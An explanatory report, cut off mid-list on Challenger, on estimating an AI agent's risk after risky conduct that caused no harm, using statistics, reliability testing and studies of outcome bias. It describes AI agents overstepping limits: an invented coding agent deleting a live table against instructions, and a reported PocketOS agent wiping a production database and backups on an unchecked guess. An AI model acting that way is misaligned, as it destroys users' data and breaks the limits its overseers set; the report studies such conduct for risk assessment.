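# Inferring an AI System's Risk from Risky Conduct That Caused No Harm

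## Risk, conduct and outcome

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, editing files and calling outside services. Agents sometimes do something that could have caused serious damage but didn't. The people responsible for the agent then have to decide whether it is more or less risky than they had thought, and whether to keep using it. Investigators in aviation, nuclear power and workplace safety have faced the same problem for decades. The problem is more complicated for AI agents because thousands of customers may run the same model at once, and a risky tendency that did no damage in one office is also present in all the others.

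### The deleted table

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A small online shop asks a coding agent to tidy its database and tells it to leave live data alone. The agent finds a table (a named block of records) called `orders_old_2`, assumes it is a test copy and deletes it without checking. The table was part of the live database, but nothing breaks because no program had read it for a year. The shop's developers had moved to a newer table and forgotten to remove the old one. The next morning, a developer reads about the deletion in the agent's log and notices that the next table in the list, `orders_2`, holds every open order in the shop.

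The agent's *conduct* is what it did, described without reference to what followed. It deleted a table from the live database, against an instruction, on an assumption it had not checked. The *outcome* is what followed, including whether anyone came to harm, and in this case nobody did. Describing the conduct as "deleting an unused table" would add a fact that the developers established only afterwards and that the agent did not have when it acted.

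On 24 April 2026, similar conduct did cause harm at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. A single call, which took nine seconds, deleted the live database and its recent backups, which were on the same volume. Customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people arriving to pick up cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, which is used for testing.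 A model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, and the whole account is Crane's own. Still, the outward conduct is close to that in the invented case, because the agent ran a destructive command without checking its assumption about what the command would delete.

### Hazard and risk

*Risk* means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, for a stated system, setting and period. The core of this definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to AI. The system, setting and period are easy to leave out but should be kept. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified time. It stresses that a model alone has no fixed level of risk, because the risk may change with the data, the deployment or the users.

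A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, regardless of how likely or severe that harm is. In the shop, the hazard is an agent with permission to delete, working in a database where live tables look like test copies. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. In her example, the hazard is a language model whose completions encode bias against some groups. To describe the risk, she adds a severity (critical) and a likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten).

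The distinction matters after a harmless event because the hazard is still there. After the deletion, the agent still has the same permission and the database still has the same confusing names. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses the definition of a hazard from the handbook of STPA, a method for finding out how complex systems become unsafe. Under this definition, a hazard is any state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surroundings, even if the actual surroundings prevented one. We therefore can't infer from a harmless outcome that there was no hazard. We may be right to infer that the risk is lower than we feared, but that inference needs an argument.

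It also affects what to do next. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a named person has to accept the remaining risk. The shop could eliminate its hazard that same morning by removing the agent's permission to delete.

### Capability and propensity

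Any agent that can write database commands can delete a table. The shop knew that before it installed one, so it learned almost nothing about the agent's *capability* from the deletion. But the deletion is evidence about the agent's *propensity*, which is how often a system would act in a given way across a stated range of situations.

*PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that offers models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found that the tendency to misuse the tools was largely independent of general capability, so greater capability is not a reason to expect a model to be safer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) measured both capability and propensity in six families of models and predicted behaviour better from the two together than from either alone. Its tests were easy multiple-choice questions on traits such as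 risk aversion, which the researchers had deliberately raised or lowered, and these conditions are quite different from work on a live database.

Their criticism of existing practice is easier to apply here. They point out that a single propensity score depends on the mix of situations in the test. Suppose the shop's agent deletes without checking in one out of ten cases where a live table looks like a copy, and never does so when the table's name contains the word "live". The same agent would score 5% on a test with equal numbers of each case and 1% on a test where one case in ten is a look-alike.

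They also warn that test results tend to mix propensity with capability when the situations vary in difficulty. The shop's agent may have skipped a check it could easily have made, or it may have been unable to tell the tables apart whatever it tried. The log shows the same deletion in both cases, but the remedies differ.

### Near misses and minor harms

A *near miss* is an event that caused no harm but could have done so had circumstances differed slightly. The deletion qualifies because the shop would have lost its open orders had it happened one line further down the list. According to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace-safety agency, the workplace standard ISO 45001 treats a near miss as an incident in which no injury or ill health occurs. Some researchers also count unsafe acts and conditions that led to no event. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*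 (2026) describes American guidance of October 2026 for AI agents, which measures nearness to a loss of control rather than to injury.

Near misses differ from minor harms, though people often group them because both cause little or no damage. Under US Forest Service definitions, any unplanned event that results in injury or property damage is an accident, even if the damage is slight, while a near miss requires circumstances that indicate serious potential for damage, injury or death. If the agent had deleted the table where the shop's staff record their lunch orders, it would have caused a trivial harm. Deleting `orders_old_2` caused no harm but came within one line of stopping the business. An evaluator who ranks incidents by damage done would rank the lunch table deletion as more serious.

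### Expected harm, factor by factor

A *safeguard* is anything outside the model's own choices that can stop its conduct from causing harm, such as a filter, a permission limit or a human reviewer. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, similarly defines a control as a mechanism outside the model's own judgment. The shop's instruction to leave live data alone was not a safeguard, because it worked only as far as the model followed it. A database account without permission to delete would have been one. *Exposure* is the number of occasions for the conduct in a given period of use.

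To estimate expected harm, take each kind of situation the agent may meet, multiply four numbers, and add up the results:

expected harm = Σ over situations *s* of P(*s*) × P(conduct | *s*) × P(harm | conduct, *s*) × average severity of that harm

The factors are the chance that the situation arises, the chance that the system engages in the conduct in that situation, the chance that the conduct causes harm, and the severity of the harm. The exposure is the number of tasks in the period multiplied by the first factor.

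This factorization extends a three-factor version in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), which multiplies the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure turns into harm, and the severity of the harm. That version assumes that harm comes only from failures and that the degree of automation does not affect the failure rate. Srivastava's *R-BED* relaxes both assumptions by conditioning every factor on the system as configured and by treating separately the harm from systems that work as intended or are misused. Replacing "failure" with "conduct" avoids having to decide first whether the deletion was a malfunction, and making the situation a separate factor distinguishes the agent's propensity from the mix of work it receives. The factorization is a chain of conditional probabilities and is true by definition, and Srivastava says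 that his version is not a validated forecast of losses.

Some invented figures for the shop's agent show how the sum behaves.

| | Look-alike live table, backups stored separately | Look-alike live table, backups stored with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a task brings up the situation | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the agent deletes without checking | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of harm given the deletion | 50% | 50% |
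| Average severity of the harm | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected harm per task | $4 | $20 |
| Expected harm over 1,000 tasks a month | $4,000 | $20,000 |

The situation in the right-hand column, which resembles PocketOS, comes up a twentieth as often as the other but supplies five-sixths of the total. The table also shows where safeguards can act. A reviewer who approves each deletion lowers the chance that the conduct causes harm, separate backups lower the severity, and an agent with no access to the live database never encounters either situation.

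Risk depends on the period as much as on the situations. On these figures, about one task in a thousand ends in a harmful deletion. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful deletion in a month of 1,000 tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.00105)^1000, or about 65%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same formula to the steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. It describes the growth as faster than proportional, which is wrong. Doubling the number of tasks can never more than double the chance, and here 2,000 tasks raise it to about 88%. The chance does still rise with the number of tasks, and this has legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues, the same system can look low-risk if the event in question is harm from one interaction, and high-risk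 if it is harm from any interaction during the year.

An average can mislead because expected harm can be small even when a ruinous loss is possible, so Srivastava wants a separate estimate of the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. Multiplication stops being useful in the extreme case. Feakins and colleagues observe that if an assessment allows even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite, which makes the product infinite whatever the other factors are. Money is an adequate measure of harm to a shop's database, but where a price makes no sense, Srivastava replaces average severity with the chance that the harm reaches a stated level.

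### Where the harmless deletion enters the sum

The deletion proves that this database contains live tables that look like test copies. If the developers had assumed it contained none, they have to raise their estimate of the chance of the situation above zero. However, spending an hour reading the table names will give them a better estimate than the incident can.

The estimated chance of the conduct also goes up, because the agent did something the shop had forbidden. How far it goes up depends on how many look-alike tables the agent had encountered, which nobody may know. One deletion at the first such table suggests a much higher chance than one deletion in five hundred, but a developer who goes to the log because a table has vanished will not have counted the times the agent checked and held back.

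The harmless outcome itself affects only the third factor, the chance of harm given the conduct. It lowers the estimated risk by an amount that depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. What the developers learn about the surroundings may well matter more. If they check the database and find that 40 of its 80 tables are unused, they can estimate the chance of harm directly as one half and hardly need the single outcome.

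Severity is the average harm across harmful cases. This case caused no harm, so its outcome adds no observation to that average. A developer can learn a good deal by checking what `orders_2` holds and where the backups are, but she could have done that without the incident.

So the same event can raise one factor and lower another, and the product may rise even though no harm occurred. Srivastava allows for this by counting the decisions affected by a failure separately from the decisions in which harm occurred. The deletion adds one to the first count and nothing to the second, so an organization that keeps only the second count will have no record of it.

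Conduct also carries over to new situations more than outcome does. An agent that deletes without checking in one kind of situation may well do so in another, including the one where the backups are deleted too. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found, for the milder traits they studied, that propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. The good outcome depended on one particular table being unused, and the agent will not encounter that table again.

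Three questions follow. How much may an evaluator infer from the harmless outcome when she knows why no harm occurred? How much may she infer from the conduct when she has seen it only once and does not know how often the agent would repeat it? And should a developer or regulator treat a system as dangerous because of its conduct, rather than wait until it has harmed someone or go by what it is able to do?

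## How much one harmless outcome lowers the estimate of risk

On the morning after the deletion, somebody at the shop will probably say that nothing broke, so the agent can't be very risky. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The agent deleted the table and no harm followed.
2. If the agent were high-risk, harm would have followed.
3. Therefore the agent is not high-risk.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is true, but the second is false. Most systems that anyone would call high-risk cause no harm on most occasions. For example, an agent that does damage on one task in ten is far too risky for a shop to keep, yet nine in ten of its tasks end without damage.

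A harmless outcome is somewhat more likely from a low-risk agent than from a high-risk one. This justifies lowering the estimate of risk by some amount, but no stronger conclusion. The amount can be small, as the following example shows.

### Two models and one occasion

Suppose the shop's agent runs on one of two models and the developers don't know which. Before the incident, they think the two are equally likely. The dangerous model takes a risky action, such as deleting a table without checking, on 50% of the occasions when it could, and the safer model does so on 0.5%. The action causes harm 20% of the time with either model. These rates are invented, and measuring them for a real model requires running it many times from the same situation.

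Over 1,000 occasions, each model would on average produce these results:

| | Dangerous model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Risky act, harm | 100 | 1 |
| Risky act, no harm | 400 | 4 |
| No risky act | 500 | 995 |
| All occasions without harm | 900 | 999 |

Say a developer hears only that nothing went wrong yesterday. Of the 1,899 harmless occasions in the table, 900 belong to the dangerous model, so the probability that the shop has the dangerous model falls from 50% to 900/1,899, or about 47%.

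Then she opens the log and finds that the agent took the risky action and caused no harm. Of the 404 occasions that match, 400 involve the dangerous model, so the probability that the agent is the dangerous model rises to about 99%.

If the same action had caused harm, she would have looked at the top row instead, where the dangerous model accounts for 100 of 101 occasions, also about 99%. Once she knows about the act, the result gives her no further evidence about which model she has, because the same fraction of each model's risky acts causes harm.

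Statisticians express this with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. For "no harm" alone, the ratio is 0.9/0.999, or about 0.90, which barely moves even odds. For "risky act, no harm" it splits into two parts:

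(0.5 / 0.005) × (0.8 / 0.8) = 100 × 1

The first fraction compares how often the two models act this way, and it contains all the evidence. The second compares how often their acts turn out harmless.

Before the incident, the chance of harm on the next occasion, averaged over the two models, was about 5.1%. It falls to 4.8% if the developer learns only that no harm occurred, but rises to 9.9%, nearly double the original estimate, if she also learns that the system acted riskily. Outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, pushes people's estimates down instead. After the increase, she needs about 44 more harmless occasions to return to even odds between the two models if she watches only outcomes, but seven if she reads the log each time and finds no risky act.

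### Changing the assumptions

The 99% depends on the hundredfold gap between the models. If the safer model took the risky action on 25% of occasions, the likelihood ratio would be only 2 and the probability would rise to 67%. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so a developer who thought there was a 1% chance of having the dangerous model would raise that to about 50% after seeing it take the risky action without causing harm. If she learned only that no harm occurred, her estimate would fall from 1% to 0.9%.

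Outcomes are more informative when the risky act is more likely to cause harm. If every risky act caused harm, observing no harm would mean that no risky act had occurred, and the probability of the dangerous model would fall from 50% to 33%. That is the largest reduction a single harmless occasion can produce with these two models.

A more serious objection is that the example gives both agents the same 20% chance of harm per act. A careful agent might take only risks that it can tell are small. Imagine an agent that also deletes live tables against instructions, but only after confirming that no program has read them for a year, so that its deletions cause harm 1% of the time. Suppose it deletes as often as the reckless agent, on half of all occasions. Only the outcome of a deletion then helps distinguish the two. The likelihood ratio for a harmless deletion is 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81,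 which lowers the probability that the agent is the reckless one from 50% to 45%. It would take 14 harmless deletions in a row to bring that probability below 5%. A single harmful deletion has a ratio of 20 and would raise it from 50% to 95%.

The objection is right that a harmless outcome can count in the agent's favour even after the evaluator knows about the act, but it counts for little. The evaluator can often tell the agents apart more quickly by looking for the careful agent's check, which is itself conduct and is in the log if the agent ran a query to make it. The outcome is most useful where the check leaves no trace. If the careful agent deletes on only 0.5% of occasions, the probability that a harmless deletion came from the reckless agent is still about 99%, because the agents differ far more in how often they delete than in how often their deletions turn out harmless.

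### What a run of harmless trials supports

In the two-model example, the developer knew how often a risky act causes harm. Usually she has to estimate that rate from trials, and so far she has only one trial.

Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of causing harm and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For a single trial the limit is 95%, so by this standard one harmless deletion rules out only a chance of harm above 95%.

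The *rule of three* approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of harm as 3/*n* after *n* trials without harm. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is too inaccurate to use for a handful of trials, but it is within about 5% of the exact limit from 30 trials on.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of harm on the next trial. If every probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, the estimate after *n* trials without harm is 1/(*n* + 2). One such trial therefore lowers it from one in two to one in three.

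| Harmless trials | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three | Laplace's estimate for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | (no use) | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.03% |

To support a claim that the chance of harm is below one in 1,000, an evaluator therefore needs 2,995 consecutive trials without harm. She must also decide what counts as a trial. Every task counts if she is estimating the chance of harm per task, but if she is estimating the chance that an unchecked deletion causes harm, she can count only unchecked deletions, and the shop has had only one.

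Laplace's rule allows a harder test of the claim that a harmless event can raise the estimate of risk. In the earlier example with two models, a developer who knows nothing about how often a risky act causes harm starts with a 12.6% estimate of the chance of harm on the next occasion. This is the average chance of the act, about 25%, times one half. After the harmless deletion, the chance of harm given the act falls by a third, to one in three, a large reduction because she began with no knowledge. But the chance of the act rises to almost 50%, so her estimate of the chance of harm still rises, to 16.5%.

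### Proving that failures are very rare

Safety engineers ran into these limits long before AI agents existed. Rules for civil aircraft required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, one type of critical system installed on 1,000 aircraft for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software had reached this level. They modelled failures as arriving at a constant unknown rate and assumed an observer with no prior opinion about the rate. If the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This chance is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without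 failure would first have to watch the program run that long without failing.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, reaches a similar result by calculating how long testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. A tester who runs one copy until it fails should expect to wait 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make testing practical either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rate at which fixes had improved one experimental program and estimated that exposing the last fault that needed fixing would take about 340,000 years.

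Butler and Finelli found an exception that matters for AI agents. A system needs far less testing time if it receives few inputs in use and can process each one quickly in a test. By their figures, a system with one input a month and a tenth of a second of testing per input would need 16 days. A shop's agent handles perhaps 1,000 tasks a month, and many copies can work through test tasks in parallel, so 3,000 trials are easily feasible. They warn that deciding whether each result was correct often takes longer than producing it. For an agent's deletions, somebody has to work out what each one would have broken.

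The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars. The report treats each mile as a trial and solves the exact limit given above for the number of trials, using the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

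By then, Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Published figures from Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now total 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports a pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, at which the fleet would have passed 275 million in July.

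Kalra and Paddock's figure, however, is for a record with no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison must include this one. With one death in the record, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to separate out fatal crashes in its statistics.

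Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to estimate the rates of more common harms, such as injuries. Kalra and Paddock expected that a few million miles could establish an injury rate, and Waymo's figures, reported by El Español, now show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The same mileage still provides rather little evidence about the rate of deaths.

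### Independent trials, an unchanged system and unchanged conditions

All these calculations rest on assumptions that fit an AI agent poorly. Strigini (2025) defended the RAND argument on an engineers' mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and pointed out that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected to the fleet of 100 cars, calculating that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but few manufacturers would leave their software unchanged for 14 years, and miles driven by an earlier version are only indirect evidence about the current one.

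The easiest assumption to overlook is that the trials are independent. Suppose the agent completes 3,000 clean tasks, 100 in each of 30 databases, and that whether it mistakes a live table for a copy depends only on how the database names its tables. The 100 tasks in each database then count as one trial, so the evaluator has 30 trials, and the 95% upper limit on the rate of this mistake is about 10% of databases rather than 0.1% of tasks.

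*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a program's *failure region*, the set of inputs that make it fail. If each input resembles the one before, a long test may never enter this region. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studied the protection system of a nuclear power plant and concluded that assuming that tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass an extensive test.

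Systems also change, often because of the incident itself. After the deletion, the shop might rewrite the agent's instructions or move to a newer model. We would expect either change to help, but the earlier record would then describe a different system. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. This problem keeps recurring for AI systems because fine-tuning and new releases keep altering them, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard calculations of time between failures are therefore insufficient. Where there is little history, it recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten.

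Littlewood and Strigini considered it a truism that the same operating system is far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Waymo's crash record also varies by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, compared about 50 million of the company's miles with human driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the robotaxis' crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, as Clubic reports from the same study. The pooled figure could badly mislead a city considering the cars. Its data also come only from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance, a limit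 that Quartz (2026) notes too.

### What prior evidence can save

An evaluator usually knows something about a system before testing it. The shop's developers may know how their permissions work, or how the same model behaved in thousands of earlier tests, and it would be wasteful to ignore that and demand 3,000 clean trials. With Bayesian statistics, the evaluator can include such knowledge as a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trials begin. But a full prior requires far more detailed opinions than anyone can justify, and one chosen for convenience can introduce hidden optimism.

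*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an evaluator estimate risk without choosing a single prior. She states only the few prior beliefs she can defend, then takes the least favourable result that any prior consistent with them could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out such worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

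A simple version shows how much there is to gain. Suppose that, before any trials, the evaluator has good grounds for being 90% sure that the chance of harm per task is at most one in 10,000. She wants to be 95% sure that it is below one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000 and the remaining 10% just above one in 1,000, where a bad system is hardest to catch. After *n* clean trials, the odds in favour of her claim are then at least

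9 × (0.9999 / 0.999)^*n*

and she needs odds of 19 to 1. She gets there after about 830 trials rather than 3,000. If her grounds made her only 50% sure at the start, she would need about 3,270, so weak prior evidence saves her nothing. Salako and Zhao extend the method so that doubts about whether the trials are independent go into the calculation as well.

The conclusion now depends entirely on the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that strong prior beliefs can provide most of the support for a conclusion, but insist that those beliefs need a scientific foundation. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, after testing for only a thousand, has to believe it before the test begins. They are especially sceptical of confidence based on a developer's methods. By Laplace's rule, a method that has produced ten safe products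 out of ten still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing on the next.

A risky act that did no harm can also make the prior less reliable. If the shop's 90% was based on the belief that the agent follows instructions, the deletion undermines that figure, and the developers can't keep using it just because nothing broke. But the deletion of an unused table gives them no reason to change the figure if it was based on the agent's account having no access to the tables holding orders.

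Regulators have mostly responded by requiring less reliability from the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it is hard to demonstrate very high reliability this way. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms.

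### Rare and severe harms

A short clean record is least informative about the most serious harms. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares severe car crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably find no grand prize and might conclude that none exists. He adds that there are an enormous number of different rare dangers, so their combined risk can be large even though each is unlikely ever to appear in the data. Some evidence suggests the same pattern in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

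The invented figures for the shop's agent show the same pattern. The expensive accident, which also destroys the backups, happens only once in 20,000 tasks but accounts for most of the expected harm. If the shop prevented it by moving its backups somewhere safe, expected harm would fall from $24,000 a month to about $4,000, but the chance of a clean month would rise only from 35% to 37%. A developer who looked only at the month's results could hardly tell whether the backups had been moved.

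She would need about 60,000 tasks without the expensive accident, or five years of work, to show from results alone that it happens less than once in 20,000 tasks. In that time, an agent with these propensities would delete around 126 look-alike tables without checking, and she could expect to find the first two deletions in the log within a month.

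## How people misjudge risk after nothing went wrong

When the developer finds those deletions in the log, she will already know that nothing broke, and people find it hard to ignore a known outcome. *Outcome bias* is clearest when a judge has all the relevant information the decision-maker had and still rates the decision by its result. *Near-miss bias* is the tendency to treat a lucky escape as a success and take more risk afterwards. Organizations can make a similar mistake over several years, as NASA did before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

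### The same decision with two results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions and they had been told to judge the thinking behind the decision.

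Across all the matched pairs, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. When the ratings differed, the students rated the success higher almost five times as often as the failure. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no, but all seven showed the bias.

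The students may have suspected that the physician knew something the description omitted. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with 40 students and gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he took the $200. They rated that choice 15.1 when they learned the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned it would have won.

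An evaluator of an AI agent cares more about what the agent will do next than about how good its last decision was. In a fourth experiment, students also predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Their predictions averaged only about 3 points higher after a good result across six matched pairs, and in one pair they were slightly lower. The gap reached 12 points in one heart case, where two hospital studies disagreed about the death rate.

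*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Both gaps are larger than in 1988, but the sizes are hard to compare because the design changed. This is the only replication listed in the 1988 paper's entry, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

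The people in this larger sample mostly thought the outcome *should* count. They rated its importance above 4 on a five-point scale, and only 44 said a judge should disregard it. Even those 44 rated successes higher. So a developer who tells her colleagues the result is irrelevant may be contradicting something they believe on reflection, and she will have to argue for her view.

Neither study included a group that never learned the result, so the gap could come from people crediting good luck, blaming bad luck, or both, and only the first applies to a harmless incident. An earlier experiment by Gino, Shu and Bazerman found that chance outcomes changed people's ratings of how ethical a decision was, especially when they could identify the victim, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm this in its main preregistered analysis. There is better evidence that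 outcomes affect ratings of a decision's quality than that they affect ratings of its ethics.

### Close calls that pass for successes

The heart patient either recovered or died, whereas the deletion at the shop was a near miss that did no damage but nearly did a great deal. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both the students and the NASA participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and gave the manager whose mission failed a significantly different rating.

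Pilots judge other pilots in much the same way. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which participants were told about pilots who took off into the same conditions and then had an uneventful flight, a close call or a crash. Participants thought the pilots who crashed had taken more risk and had worse judgement than those with uneventful flights. They judged pilots who had close calls very much like those with uneventful flights.

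In one of their later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures but also told one group about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. This choice can be defended, because a harmless outcome is some evidence of lower risk, though usually weak evidence. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people had lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, and concluded that they felt safer without necessarily doing so. If that is right, asking people to estimate the probability won't reveal the problem. A developer could report the same probability after a near miss as before it and still give the agent wider permissions.

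*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes such choices to *base-rate neglect*, in which people give too little weight to how often similar cases end badly and too much to the details of the case at hand.

But people don't always relax after a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied a household and a Caribbean cruise threatened by hurricanes, and an oil rig facing a dangerous storm. People who saw the earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur became less cautious, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more cautious. The paper counts only good outcomes that depended on chance as near misses, so in these cases people who conclude that the house or rig held up are crediting it for luck. According to the abstract,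 quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards.

*Interpreting Near Misses*, from the American workplace health association AIHA, uses the researchers' labels "resilient" and "vulnerable" for these two readings and notes that they are mostly ways of seeing the same event. A manager at the shop might hear that the agent deleted a table and orders kept coming in, or that it came within one line of deleting every open order. Both reports are true, but the manager is likely to respond differently to each, so whoever writes the incident report has considerable influence over what happens to the agent.

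AIHA also claims that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before anything bad happens. But Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies by the same three researchers in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss involving a flood or hurricane. The NASA staff and the pilots did no better. Management can help. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA recorded near misses better and made more use of them when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

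### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

In her 1996 account of why NASA launched Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process she called the *normalization of deviance*. A group finds something that departs from its own standard, decides that this instance is acceptable, and then uses it as the standard for judging the next one.

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, moved away from the original standard in stages:

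1. The design allowed no erosion of the rings by hot gas.
2. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. The flight itself had gone well.
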